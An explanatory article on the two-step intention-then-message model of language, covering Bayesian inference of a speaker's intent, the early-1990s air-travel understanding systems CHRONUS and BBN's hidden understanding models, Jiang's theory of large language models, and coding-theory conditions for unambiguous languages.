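# Language as a communicative code: speakers' intentions, messages and ambiguity

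## The two-step model of choosing an intention and then a message

In computational linguistics, the two-step model is a probabilistic description of how people produce language. A speaker first chooses an intention, something to convey, and then chooses a message that expresses it. The listener receives only the message and has to infer the intention from it. Engineers built language-understanding systems for air travel on this model in the early 1990s. Theorists have since used it to explain the behaviour of large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next word.

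*Hidden Understanding Models of Natural Language* (Miller, Bobrow and colleagues) describes the two steps as deciding "what to say" and then "how to say it". *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) uses θ (theta) for the intention, Θ for the set of all possible intentions, and x for the message. A message is one unit of language, such as a sentence in English or a statement in a programming language.

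The word "message" has a different meaning in information theory. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of that field, describes communication as reproducing at one place a message selected at another. A transmitter turns this message into a signal, such as the dots and dashes of a telegraph. Shannon's message therefore corresponds to the intention in the two-step model, and his signal corresponds to the message. Shannon also treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem, whereas the listener's only task in the two-step model is to recover it.

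### What an intention is

The definition of communicative intent in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) fits the two-step model well. People talk for a purpose, whether to inform someone, ask for something, or just socialise. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each joining an expression to an intent it can evoke, and understanding as retrieving the intent from the expression. The two-step model adds numbers for how common each intent is and how often speakers with that intent pick each expression.

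An intention in this sense differs from the conventional meaning of the words, which stays constant across occasions. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) illustrates the difference with Wittgenstein's builder, who shouts "Slab!" to a coworker. By convention the word means a slab, but the builder wants the coworker to bring one, and θ stands for that request. An intention also differs from a fact about the world. A traveller who asks for flights to an airport that closed last year has a definite intention, even though it rests on a false belief.

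Only the speaker has direct access to θ, so statisticians call it a latent, or hidden, variable. Language models lack this access on a large scale. Andreas (2022) points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that individual people wrote the training documents to achieve specific goals, but a model has access only to the text during training. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, give the example of a text that begins "Albert Einstein was". It could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise", and the best continuation depends on the writer's task. If the task is to identify Einstein's profession, "a physicist" becomes far more probable than the others.

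### The probabilities in the model

Two sets of probabilities define the model. The prior, q(θ), is the probability of an intention before the listener has seen any message. The message distribution, q(x|θ), is the probability that a speaker with intention θ produces message x (the vertical bar reads "given"). For each intention, the probabilities of all the messages that could express it add up to 1. Jiao and colleagues describe how a writer produces a long text in this model. The writer picks one word or word fragment at a time, each with a probability that depends on θ and on everything written so far. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities.

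Multiplying the prior by the message distribution gives the joint probability that a speaker has intention θ and also says x. The same message can often come from several intentions, so its overall probability is a sum over all of them:

q(x) = Σ q(θ) q(x|θ), with the sum running over every θ in Θ.

This quantity is the marginal distribution of text. It describes what an observer would find by counting messages without asking anyone what they meant.

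The listener needs the reverse of the message distribution, i.e. the probability of an intention given the message. This is the posterior, q(θ|x), and Bayes' rule supplies it:

q(θ|x) = q(θ) q(x|θ) / q(x).

Bayes' rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any message x that can occur, meaning q(x) is above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls it a mathematical triviality of great practical value, because the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis is typically easier to find out than the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The same applies to language, where one can estimate the probability of a message given an intention by asking a hundred people who want to buy a ticket what they would say at the desk.

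### A traveller asks for Boston

Suppose travellers come to an airline's desk with one of three intentions: to list the flights to Boston (L), to buy a ticket to Boston (B) or to cancel one (C). The prior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

Travellers who want a list of flights say only "Boston, please" with probability 0.4, those who want to buy a ticket with probability 0.5, and those who want to cancel one with probability 0.1. Otherwise, they use an explicit sentence that only travellers with the same intention use: "List the flights to Boston", "Sell me a ticket to Boston" or "Cancel my ticket to Boston".

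| Intention | Prior | Probability of "Boston, please" given the intention | Joint probability with "Boston, please" | Posterior after "Boston, please" | Joint probability with the explicit sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, list flights | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.600 | 0.36 |
| B, buy a ticket | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| C, cancel a ticket | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.60 |

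Of 1,000 hypothetical travellers, 600 want a list, 300 want to buy and 100 want to cancel. The clerk hears "Boston, please" from 240 of the first group, 150 of the second and 10 of the third, so 240 of the 400 travellers who say it, or 60%, want a list. The marginal probabilities of the four messages are 0.40 for "Boston, please", 0.36 for the explicit request for a list, 0.15 for the explicit purchase and 0.09 for the explicit cancellation.

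The three probabilities of "Boston, please" in the third column add up to 1 only by coincidence. They belong to three different groups of speakers, and nothing in the model constrains their sum, whereas the posteriors must always add up to 1.

A clerk who wants only the most probable intention can compare the products 0.24, 0.15 and 0.01 without dividing them by q(x), which is the same for every intention. Miller and colleagues' system searched for the best meaning in this way.

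The posterior of L is 0.6, the same as before the traveller spoke. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior times the ratio q(x|θ)/q(x), which is how often speakers with intention θ use message x divided by how often speakers in general use it. For L the ratio is 0.4/0.4 = 1, so "Boston, please" is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls irrelevant evidence for L.

The message still gives information about the other intentions. The ratio for B is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.375. The ratio for C is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.025. The clerk can now nearly rule out a cancellation, but a guess of L is no more likely to be correct than it was before the message.

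A message is unambiguous if only one intention could have produced it. Each of the three explicit sentences is unambiguous because it gives its intention a posterior of 1. A message is nearly unambiguous if its most probable intention, called the dominant intention, has a posterior of at least 1 − ε for some small number ε (epsilon). "Boston, please" falls well short of this threshold because its dominant intention has a posterior of 0.6.

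### The assumptions

Jiang assumes that every message expresses a "single and definite intention", though an intention may be composite. A traveller who wants to cancel one ticket and buy another has a single intention with two parts, and Θ must contain that combination as a separate member. This makes Θ larger, since three simple intentions yield seven possible combinations if one counts each intention alone, each pair and all three together. Someone who says "Boston, please" while still wavering between looking and buying has neither L nor B, and the model can accommodate this person only if "undecided" counts as a further intention.

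Jiang also assumes that Θ is a countable set of distinct intentions and that it is complete. Countable means that one could number the intentions 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended. The shades in a continuous colour space cannot be numbered this way. If a speaker has a particular shade of blue in mind, any one exact shade will ordinarily have probability zero both before and after the message, so no shade can be dominant. Cheng and Cotterell allow such meanings in their model. They measure distances between meanings and check whether the listener's guess is within a chosen distance of the right one.

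Completeness matters because the posteriors add up to 1 over the intentions in Θ. If some travellers want to change the date of a ticket and Θ does not include that intention, the calculation will still divide all the probability among L, B and C.

The ambiguity of a message also depends on how finely the model divides intentions. If L is split into two equally common intentions, listing morning flights and listing evening flights, and travellers with either intention still say "Boston, please" with probability 0.4, each has a posterior of 0.30. Buying a ticket, still at 0.375, then becomes the dominant intention, even though travellers behave as before. A figure for a message's ambiguity therefore means little unless one knows which intentions the model distinguishes.

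The model also requires the listener to know where each message begins and ends. This is easy in the artificial languages that Jiang built for experiments, where every message is twenty letters followed by a newline. Ordinary text has full stops, but a sentence may not match a single intention. "Boston, please. Tomorrow, if possible." could be two messages or one. Jiang usually applies the two steps to a sentence, while Jiao and colleagues apply them to a whole document, with one θ for all of it.

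For a text of several messages, Jiang gives each message its own intention and puts a joint prior on the sequence of intentions:

q(x₁, …, xₘ) = Σ q(θ₁, …, θₘ) q(x₁|θ₁) ⋯ q(xₘ|θₘ), with the sum running over all sequences of intentions.

Coherent sequences, such as looking at flights and then buying a ticket, have a high prior, and incoherent ones have a low prior. Using a product in the formula means assuming that, once the intentions are fixed, the wording of one message has no influence on the wording of the next. Mentioning a flight in one message therefore could not lead a traveller to call it "that one" in the next, unless the intention already included the reference.

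The basic model also has no separate term for context. Cheng and Cotterell add one, which covers everything apart from the current utterance, such as who is speaking and what they said before. The context affects which meaning the speaker has, which words the speaker chooses and how the listener interprets them. In the airline example, the priors of L and B might be reversed, to 0.3 and 0.6, at a counter that mainly sells tickets. If travellers there choose their words as before, "Boston, please" gives B a posterior of about 0.70 and L only 0.28. One can keep the basic model and treat all its probabilities as belonging to one fixed context, but the listener must then know which context that is. Cheng and Cotterell explicitly assume that speaker and listener share the context. They also analyse only a single turn, so the clerk cannot ask "Do you want to buy a ticket?", and for simplicity they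 assume that the words arrive without distortion.

A listener who applies Bayes' rule needs to know the probabilities. These are stipulated in the example, but Jiang concedes that for real language neither the members of Θ nor the true probabilities are available. A designer who keeps to a narrow subject such as air travel can choose the intentions by hand and estimate the probabilities from sentences that people have labelled with their meanings. The model came into practical use this way.

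## How the model entered language processing

Engineers took the two-step model from speech recognition and machine translation, which already used Shannon's picture of communication. In that picture, a sender transmits something over a channel, noise distorts it, and the receiver tries to recover the original. The receiver can use Bayes' rule to find the most probable original, just as the airline clerk finds the most probable intention. Engineers call this the noisy-channel approach.

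### From sounds and French sentences to meanings

In speech recognition, the words are the original and the sound is the distorted version. Given acoustic measurements A, a recogniser looks for the words W that maximise P(A|W) P(W). The first factor describes how people pronounce words, and the second describes which sequences of words are common. According to Pieraccini and Levin's *A Learning Approach to Natural Language Understanding*, most recognisers of the early 1990s worked this way.

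Around 1990, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM applied the same idea to translation. To translate a French sentence into English, they treated the French as a distorted version of an English original and searched for the most likely original. Splitting the problem into two factors is practical because one of them, how common each English sentence is, can be estimated from English text alone. Only the other factor requires pairs of translated sentences.

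Pieraccini and Levin of AT&T Bell Laboratories saw understanding as another translation problem, from a natural language into a formal language for meanings. In their model, the speaker's meaning is the original message, and the choice of words and the sound of the voice together make up the channel.

### CHRONUS

AT&T's system, CHRONUS, answered spoken or typed questions about flights. Its data came from the Air Travel Information System project (ATIS), which the US Defense Department's research agency sponsored. The project gave volunteers a trip to plan and had them talk to a person simulating a machine. Their speech was full of hesitations and false starts, such as "from uh sss from the Philadelphia airport um at ooh". Pieraccini and Levin considered writing grammar rules by hand for such language "an endless job", and wanted a system that learned from examples.

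CHRONUS represents a meaning as a sequence of concepts with values, such as a destination with the value Boston. The version that Pieraccini and Levin describe has 48 concepts, and every word in a sentence helps to express one of them. The listener sees the words but not the concepts. This makes it a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes step by step and produces a visible output at each step. The states are concepts and the outputs are words. For a sentence of n words, the joint probability of the words and their concepts is

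P(W, C) = P(c₁) P(w₁|c₁) × Π P(cᵢ|cᵢ₋₁) P(wᵢ|wᵢ₋₁, cᵢ), with the product running from i = 2 to n.

Each concept depends only on the concept before it, and each word depends only on its own concept and the word before it. The concept probabilities form the prior, q(θ), and the word probabilities form the message distribution, q(x|θ). An intention is a whole sequence of concepts with their values, so 48 concepts can define an enormous Θ without a list of its members.

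Pieraccini and Levin give this example of a labelled sentence:

| Words | Concept | Role |
|---|---|---|
| what type of | question | what the speaker asks for |
| economy | a_fare | a property of the fare, placed before the noun |
| fare | subject | what the question is about |
| could I get | q_attr | a second piece of the question |
| from San Francisco | origin | where the flight starts |
| to Dallas | destin | where the flight ends |

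The question is split into two pieces, with other concepts between them. CHRONUS can only represent a flat sequence, so its designers gave the second piece its own label.

With 48 concepts, there are about 7 × 10²¹ ways to label the sentence's 13 words. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable labelling without trying them all. It goes through the sentence word by word and, for each concept the current word could express, keeps only the most probable labelling up to that point. It can discard the others because the rest of the calculation depends only on the latest word and its concept. This reduces the work to about 28,000 comparisons. Other components then fill in the values, add missing details from earlier questions and write a database query.

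### How well CHRONUS worked

An early version appears in Pieraccini, Levin and Lee's *Stochastic Representation of Conceptual Structure in the ATIS Task*. They first trained a small model on 50 computer-generated travel requests and tested it on 775 others, where it confused the origin or destination in 55. They then ruled out any labelling that used the origin or destination concept twice or gave both the same city, and only one error remained. In the two-step model, this amounts to giving some intentions a prior probability of zero.

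For real questions, they labelled 547 sentences by hand with 44 concepts. On the February 1991 test, the model labelled 671 of 713 concepts correctly, and got every concept right in 119 of 148 sentences (80.4%). It could use context to interpret an ambiguous word such as "between". In "between Baltimore and Atlanta", it labelled the cities as origin and destination, but it labelled "between 4 in the afternoon and 9 in the evening" as a time. Some mistakes came from a lack of examples. The airline name "Eastern" never occurred in the training sentences, so the model labelled it as part of a flight number. Pieraccini and Levin later raised the share of fully correct sentences to 88.5% by grouping similar words and leaving out "a" and "the".

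Because labelling the concepts correctly does not guarantee a correct answer, the February 1992 test scored the complete system on the information it retrieved for 687 sentences. With typed input, CHRONUS answered 68% correctly and 18% incorrectly, and declined to answer 14%. When a speech recogniser supplied the input, these figures were 52%, 26% and 22%. Pieraccini and Levin examined the 121 wrong answers from the typed test and found that the concept model had caused only 30. The component that wrote database queries caused 52, about half of them because its rules of interpretation differed from the official ones.

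The test needed such rules because its questions were often vague. If someone asks for "late evening" flights, the correct answer depends on when late evening begins and on which details to list. A committee settled many of these questions by convention. It also set the minimum and maximum information allowed in each answer. The scores therefore measure agreement with the committee's reading, which may differ from what the traveller meant.

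CHRONUS also could not distinguish some intentions. "Is the earliest flight going to Boston on a seven four seven" asks what kind of aircraft the earliest Boston flight uses. "Is the earliest flight on a seven four seven going to Boston" asks where the earliest 747 is going. Both sentences contain the same concepts and values, and the system ignored their order when it compared meanings. More training data could not have fixed this, because both questions corresponded to the same member of Θ.

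### Hidden understanding models

The research company BBN addressed this kind of problem by representing meanings as trees. In Miller and colleagues' system, a flight is a node with its airline, number, origin and destination below it, and each of these can have parts of its own. The words are at the bottom of the tree.

The semantic model, which covers "what to say", has a small network for each concept. In the flight network, for example, the probability of moving from origin to destination is high because people usually mention the destination straight after the origin. The lexical model, which covers "how to say it", gives the probability of each word from the previous word and the part of the tree it belongs to. The probability of a tree together with its words is the product of the probabilities of all these steps. A version of the Viterbi algorithm searches for the best tree, dropping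 very improbable ones.

He and Young (2005), in *Semantic processing using the Hidden Vector State model*, show how representing nested concepts can help a model interpret a sentence. In "Which flights arrive in Burbank from Denver on Saturday", a flat model like the one in CHRONUS labelled Saturday as the day of departure because "from Denver" came just before it. Their model, which tracks the concepts that enclose each word, connected Saturday with "arrive".

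Miller and colleagues trained their system on 5,700 sentences and tested it on another 300. It matched the reference meaning exactly for 85%, found a correct meaning in a different form for 8%, and was wrong for 7%. However, the sentences were relatively easy, because the researchers kept only those that BBN's older rule-based system, Delphi, had fully analysed and answered correctly. Delphi had also produced the reference meanings.

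The official evaluation of December 1993 was harder. Miller and colleagues report an error rate of 26%, while Miller, Schwartz and colleagues give 23% in *Statistical Language Processing Using Hidden Understanding Models*. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report the official results in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, which lists two BBN systems, at 14.7% and 22.4%. They do not identify which is the hidden understanding model, but 22.4% is closer to the other two figures. They also warn that developers sometimes quoted preliminary scores, which may explain the differences.

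Carnegie Mellon University had the best result, with an error rate of 9.3%. AT&T scored 10.2%, but its entry used Carnegie Mellon's language component, so this figure does not measure CHRONUS. BBN's researchers blamed nearly half of their errors on programming problems, especially in the unfinished connection between the new model and Delphi. Even without half of its errors, BBN's system would still have been behind Carnegie Mellon's. Levin and Pieraccini (1995) report in *Concept-based spontaneous speech understanding system* that CHRONUS did better a year later, reaching state-of-the-art accuracy in the 1994 evaluation.

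### Adding the conversation

Many questions made sense only in context. A traveller might say "I want to fly from Boston to Denver" and then ask "Which flights are available on Tuesday?" In the 1993 evaluation, the BBN system with the 22.4% error rate got 16.1% of the self-contained sentences wrong and 31.1% of those that depended on earlier ones.

BBN's next system also learned to use context. In *A Fully Statistical Approach to Natural Language Interfaces*, Miller, Stallard and colleagues describe three stages, each with its own trained model. The first analyses the sentence, the second works out its meaning in isolation, and the third adjusts that meaning to fit the conversation. Each meaning has 23 slots for details such as origin, destination and day. When the new sentence leaves a slot empty that the previous meaning filled, the third stage estimates the probability that the old value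 still applies. For example, Boston and Denver should carry over to the question about Tuesday. Tuesday probably should not carry over if the traveller then asks for return flights from Denver to Boston.

In principle, the probability of a meaning is a sum over every analysis that leads to it. Miller and colleagues used only the most probable analysis, assuming that it accounts for most of the sum. This assumption is similar to that of a dominant intention, but it applies to the analyses behind a meaning rather than to the meanings themselves.

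BBN tested successive versions on the December 1994 air-travel test:

| Source | Error rate, all sentences | Error rate, self-contained sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 21.6% | not given |
| Schwartz and colleagues, 1996 | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Schwartz and colleagues, 1997 | 13.7% | 9.7% |

The second row comes from *Language understanding using hidden understanding models* (Schwartz, Miller and colleagues, 1996), and the third from *Hidden understanding models for statistical sentence understanding* (Schwartz, Miller and colleagues, 1997). From 1996 to 1997, the overall error rate fell slightly while the rate for self-contained sentences rose slightly, so the improvement must have come from sentences that depended on context.

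### What these systems required

All these systems needed people to decide in advance what a speaker could mean. AT&T's designers chose their concepts with a typical database question in mind. They also compiled groups of synonyms and wrote the tables that linked phrases to values. The label "dummy" covered any phrase that was irrelevant to the database, including "I would like to fly" in one early example.

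The systems also needed training sentences with labelled meanings. At BBN, people labelled the first 100 sentences of one collection by hand. The system then labelled new sentences, people corrected the labels, and the researchers retrained it on the larger set. One person could label 200 sentences a day this way. AT&T used the official answers to save labour. If its system, CHRONUS, answered a question correctly, the researchers assumed that it had also labelled the words correctly and added the sentence to the training data. This method labelled almost 80% of a set of 4,500 sentences and left the rest for people to label. Pieraccini and Levin found that it reinforced what the system had already learned but could not add radically new expressions or concepts.

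He and Young considered fully labelled trees unrealistic for most practical applications. Their model needs only the meaning of each training sentence, without labels showing which words express which part. On air-travel questions it scored 89.3%, against 85.8% for a flat model trained on similarly light labels. The score combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of correct details that the model extracts. The model still needs a list of concepts drawn up by people.

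The narrow subject made such a list possible, but some travellers still asked for things outside it. In the 1993 test, the evaluators classed only 773 of the 965 utterances (80%) as answerable and left the rest out of the scores for understanding. The published error rates therefore cover only speakers whose intentions fitted the task, which makes the assumption of a complete Θ look safer than it was.

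### Learning the hidden variable from text

Topic models removed the need for labelled meanings. David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published the best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation, in 2003. It also describes text as the product of hidden choices. Each document has a mixture of topics, such as 70% travel and 30% finance. To produce a word, the model picks a topic from this mixture and then a word from that topic's distribution. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and an algorithm estimates the topics and mixtures from unlabelled documents. People usually name the topics afterwards by looking at their most probable words.

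A topic is much coarser than an intention. Someone who wants to buy a ticket to Boston and someone who wants to cancel one use mostly the same words, so a topic model is likely to treat their requests alike. It also ignores word order, so it gives "flights from Boston to Denver" and "flights from Denver to Boston" the same probability. Topic models showed that an algorithm could learn a hidden variable from text alone, but that variable was the topic, and an airline clerk needs to know the customer's intention.

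Jiang cites the AT&T and BBN systems and latent Dirichlet allocation as earlier uses of the two-step model. Jiang attributes its limited practical use to the unknown intentions and the unknown probabilities, which earlier, small statistical models could estimate only roughly. Jiang's 2023 paper builds on work by Xie and colleagues on how language models learn from examples in a prompt. It keeps the intentions in the theory but does not try to list them. A large language model learns only the marginal distribution of text, q(x). Jiang argues that this is enough for the model to respond to the intention behind a prompt if the language is not too ambiguous.

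This means the model is no longer limited to air travel and doesn't need hand-labelled sentences, but it also makes the model harder to test. CHRONUS produced a list of concepts that Pieraccini and Levin could compare with the correct one, and they could trace a wrong answer to the component responsible. A language model produces only more text, with no θ to inspect. Jiang therefore had to return to a hand-made set of intentions for the experiments, which used artificial languages with just six intentions.

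## Messages that fix their intention exactly

A message x fixes its intention exactly if some intention θ₀ has a posterior of 1:

q(θ₀|x) = 1.

Jiang calls a language unambiguous if every message that can occur meets this condition. The travellers' language in the airline example is ambiguous, because "Boston, please" does not meet it.

### Three forms of the condition

The following statements about a language are equivalent:

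1. Every message that can occur gives one intention a posterior of 1.
2. No message can come from two different intentions that both have a positive prior.
3. The conditional entropy of the intention given the message is zero.

To get from statement 1 to statement 2, suppose that x gives θ₀ a posterior of 1. The posteriors add up to 1, so all other intentions have a posterior of 0. By Bayes' rule, q(θ) q(x|θ) = 0 for each of them. Any of them with a positive prior therefore has q(x|θ) = 0, so speakers with that intention never say x.

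Conversely, suppose only one intention with a positive prior, θ₀, can produce x. The sum that defines q(x) then has a single nonzero term, q(θ₀) q(x|θ₀). The posterior of θ₀ is this term divided by q(x), so it equals 1.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the intention that remains after the message, in bits:

H(θ|x) = −Σ q(x) Σ q(θ|x) log₂ q(θ|x).

The outer sum runs over the messages that can occur and the inner sum over the intentions, with 0 log₂ 0 counted as 0. For a probability p, −p log₂ p is never negative, and it is zero only if p is 0 or 1. The whole sum is therefore zero exactly when every posterior is 0 or 1. Since the posteriors for each message add up to 1, one of them must be 1, which is statement 1. In the airline example, the explicit sentences contribute nothing to the conditional entropy, and all 0.44 bits come from "Boston, please".

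In *Homework 1*, a problem set for an information theory course, Chakrabarti (2006) asks students to prove that if the conditional entropy of Y given X is zero, Y is a function of X. A listener to an unambiguous language could therefore use a dictionary that lists one intention for each message, without knowing any probabilities. If the priors of L, B and C changed from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, "List the flights to Boston" would still mean L.

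The condition is also fragile, because even a rare slip of the tongue can break it. Suppose that one in 10,000 travellers who want to cancel a ticket says "List the flights to Boston" by mistake. The joint probability of this mistake is 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001, and the posterior of L falls from 1 to 0.36/0.36001, or about 0.99997. The difference is negligible for almost any practical purpose, but the sentence no longer meets the exact condition.

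Jiang also concludes that if only θ₀ can produce x, the joint probability of x with any other intention is zero, and its joint probability with θ₀ equals the marginal probability q(x). For example, "List the flights to Boston" has a marginal probability of 0.36, and its joint probability with L is also 0.36. Someone who counts messages can therefore find this joint probability without knowing any intentions, but cannot tell from the count which intention it belongs to.

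### Several messages for one intention

The condition restricts how many intentions a message can have, but any number of messages can express the same intention. Jiang makes this explicit for both unambiguous and nearly unambiguous languages. Synonyms therefore don't violate the condition. If half of the explicit buyers say "Sell me a ticket to Boston" and the other half say "I'd like to buy a ticket to Boston", each sentence has a joint probability of 0.075 with B and zero with L and C, so the posterior of B is 1 given either sentence.

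In an unambiguous language, every intention with a positive prior needs at least one message of its own, so a language with a thousand such intentions needs at least a thousand messages.

Entropy separates variety in what people mean from variety in how they say it. The entropy of a set of alternatives, H, is the average uncertainty about which one will occur. In an unambiguous language,

H(x) = H(θ) + H(x|θ).

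The last term is the uncertainty about the wording once the intention is known. Suppose all travellers use explicit sentences, and buyers choose between their two versions at random. The intentions have an entropy of 1.30 bits and the messages 1.60 bits. The extra 0.3 bits come from the 30% of travellers who want to buy, each of whom makes a one-bit choice of wording. This choice gives the clerk no information about the intention, but it doesn't make the intention ambiguous either.

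### Messages strung together

Messages that are unambiguous on their own can become ambiguous when sent one after another. In English, "Don't stop" is one instruction, while "Don't. Stop." is two, with the opposite effect. Coding theory, the branch of information theory that studies how to represent data as strings of symbols, has exact terms for this problem.

A code assigns a string, called a codeword, to each item a sender might want to transmit. Unlike a speaker in the two-step model, the sender has no choice of wording. A code is non-singular if different items have different codewords, so that a single codeword fixes the intended item exactly. As Roughan (2013) explains in *Information Theory*, the extension of a code turns a sequence of items into a string by joining their codewords, and a code is uniquely decodable if its extension is also non-singular, meaning that different sequences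 always produce different strings. A prefix code meets the stricter condition that no codeword is the beginning of another.

Suppose that a terminal at the airline's desk sends each traveller's request as a string of zeros and ones:

| Codeword for L | Codeword for B | Codeword for C | Kind of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01 | 01 | singular, because 01 could be B or C |
| 0 | 01 | 10 | non-singular, but not uniquely decodable |
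| 0 | 01 | 11 | uniquely decodable, but not a prefix code |
| 0 | 10 | 11 | prefix code |

The code {0, 01, 10} gives each intention its own codeword, so a single request has an ambiguity of zero. But *Uniquely Decipherable Codes*, a textbook chapter, points out that the string 010 can be split as 0·10 or as 01·0. At the airline's desk, it could mean a list followed by a cancellation or a purchase followed by a list. If successive travellers' intentions are independent, these sequences have prior probabilities of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the more probable one has a posterior probability of only 0.75.

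The code {0, 01, 11} avoids this but can keep the receiver waiting. Roweis (2006) shows in *Uniquely and Instantaneously Decodable Codes* that a 0 followed by a long run of 1s starts with the codeword 0 if the number of 1s is even and with 01 if it is odd. The receiver cannot identify the first request until the run ends, and the run can be any length. With a prefix code, the receiver can identify each codeword as soon as its last symbol arrives.

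#### The Kraft–McMillan inequality

Short codewords are scarce, and the Kraft–McMillan inequality expresses how scarce. A uniquely decodable code with codewords of lengths l₁, l₂, …, made from an alphabet of D symbols, exists if and only if

Σ D^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

The same inequality is necessary and sufficient for a prefix code with these lengths to exist. In a prefix code over zeros and ones, a quarter of all longer strings begin with a given codeword of length 2, and none of those strings can be another codeword. The shares of all the codewords therefore cannot add up to more than 1, as the inequality requires.

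The proof for uniquely decodable codes works by counting. Raising the sum, K, to the power n gives one term for each sequence of n codewords. A sequence with a total length of m symbols has the term D^(−m). Different sequences must produce different strings, and only D^m strings have length m, so the terms for each length add up to at most 1. The total length is at most n × l_max, where l_max is the length of the longest codeword, so Kⁿ ≤ n × l_max for every n. K must therefore be at most 1, because otherwise Kⁿ would grow exponentially and eventually exceed n × l_max, which grows only in proportion to n.

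Roweis gives the example of five binary codewords of length 2. Their sum is 5/4, so no such code can be uniquely decodable. The inequality can rule out a set of lengths, but it cannot show that a particular code works. The code {0, 01, 10} satisfies the inequality, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, but it is not uniquely decodable. The inequality guarantees only that some code with lengths 1, 2 and 2 works, such as {0, 10, 11}.

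#### The Sardinas–Patterson test

Checking whether a particular code is uniquely decodable requires a different method, the Sardinas–Patterson test. *Elements of Information Theory* (2006) describes it as a search for "dangling suffixes". If one codeword is the beginning of another, the leftover part of the longer one is a dangling suffix. Any string with two readings must start with such a pair, and the reading with the shorter codeword must then continue with the dangling suffix. The test compares each dangling suffix with every codeword, and whenever one is the beginning of the other, the leftover part is a new dangling suffix. The code is uniquely decodable if and only if no dangling suffix is itself a codeword.

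For {0, 01, 10}, the test runs as follows:

1. 0 is the beginning of 01, which leaves 1.
2. 1 is the beginning of 10, which leaves 0.
3. 0 is a codeword, so the code fails.

The steps also produce the ambiguous string. One reading starts with 01 and the other with 0. Adding the codeword 10 to the second reading gives 010, which is longer than the first reading by a final 0. Adding the codeword 0 to the first reading makes it 010 as well.

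For {0, 01, 11}, the first step also leaves 1. This 1 is the beginning of 11, and removing it leaves 1 again. The test finds no new suffixes, and 1 is not a codeword, so the code passes. The repetition corresponds to the unlimited wait that Roweis describes. The test always ends for a finite code, because every dangling suffix is the end of some codeword and there are only finitely many such endings.

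Roweis considers the test of little practical use because an engineer can always choose a prefix code with the same codeword lengths. This doesn't help listeners, who have to interpret a language that already exists.

#### Marking the boundaries

If every codeword ends with a marker that occurs nowhere else, no codeword can be the beginning of another, so any non-singular code becomes a prefix code. This adds one symbol to each message. Jiang's artificial languages use a newline as the end marker, so the exact condition only needs to hold for single messages.

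Jiao and colleagues make a similar assumption about prompts that contain several examples. They separate the examples with a delimiter, such as a semicolon, and assume that delimiters come only from intentions that produce nothing else. Ordinary punctuation is less reliable, since the full stop in "Dr. Smith" doesn't end a sentence and a semicolon can occur in the middle of an example.

### Are programming languages unambiguous?

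Jiang gives computer languages as the standard example of unambiguous languages. A programmer can write many different programs for the same task, but each program performs one particular computation. Jiang adds that even a program with bugs still carries out a specific action.

The claim that a program fixes its intention exactly is largely correct if the intention is the computation that the program performs. The rules of the language then work like the listener's dictionary, assigning a computation to each program. The rules of some languages have gaps. The C standard, for example, does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the two sides of an addition, so the same text can behave differently with different compilers. The claim therefore needs a fixed compiler, machine and input, much as the basic two-step model needs a fixed context.

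The claim fails if an intention is what the programmer wanted. Suppose that 1,000 programmers each write a line that selects cheap flights. Half want fares below $300, and they all write "price < 300". The other half want fares of $300 or less, but only 450 of them correctly write "price <= 300", while 50 write "price < 300" by mistake. The computer leaves out flights that cost exactly $300 for all 550 copies of "price < 300". Only 500 of the 550 programmers who wrote that line wanted this, so the posterior probability that the intention was "below $300" is about 0.91. A colleague who reads the line cannot tell from the text whether it contains a bug.

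Jiang's argument uses both meanings of "intention". When Jiang explains that many programs can serve the same purpose, the intention is the task the programmer sets out to accomplish. In the remark about bugs, it is what the program does. The two-step model requires the first meaning, because the speaker chooses θ before writing the message. The 50 programmers who made a mistake never chose the computation their program performs. Programming languages are therefore unambiguous for a compiler, which has to determine what the program does, but not for someone trying to work out what the programmer wanted to achieve.

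### Finer and coarser intentions

The same message can be unambiguous with one set of intentions and highly ambiguous with another. Suppose a message gives θ₀ a posterior of 1, so its ambiguity is 0. If θ₀ is split into two finer intentions, each with half its prior, and speakers with either one choose their messages as before, then each finer intention has half the joint probability with the message. Each therefore has a posterior of 0.5, and the message's ambiguity rises to 0.5. This would happen to "List the flights to Boston" if L were split into morning and evening flights. Splitting θ₀ into k equally likely intentions raises the ambiguity to 1 − 1/k, which approaches 1 as k grows.

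Splitting an intention into narrower ones adds no ambiguity if speakers mark the difference in their messages. For example, one could divide the intention to sort a list of names according to the sorting method the programmer has in mind. As long as programmers implement the method they choose, the program shows which one it was, and the ambiguity stays at zero.

Merging intentions never makes a message more ambiguous. The posterior of a merged intention is the sum of the posteriors of its parts, so the highest posterior cannot fall. "Boston, please" has an ambiguity of 0.4 when L and B are separate. Merging them into "interested in a new trip" gives a posterior of 0.975 and reduces the ambiguity to 0.025. Merging all three intentions makes every message unambiguous, but only because the listener then has just one possible intention to consider.

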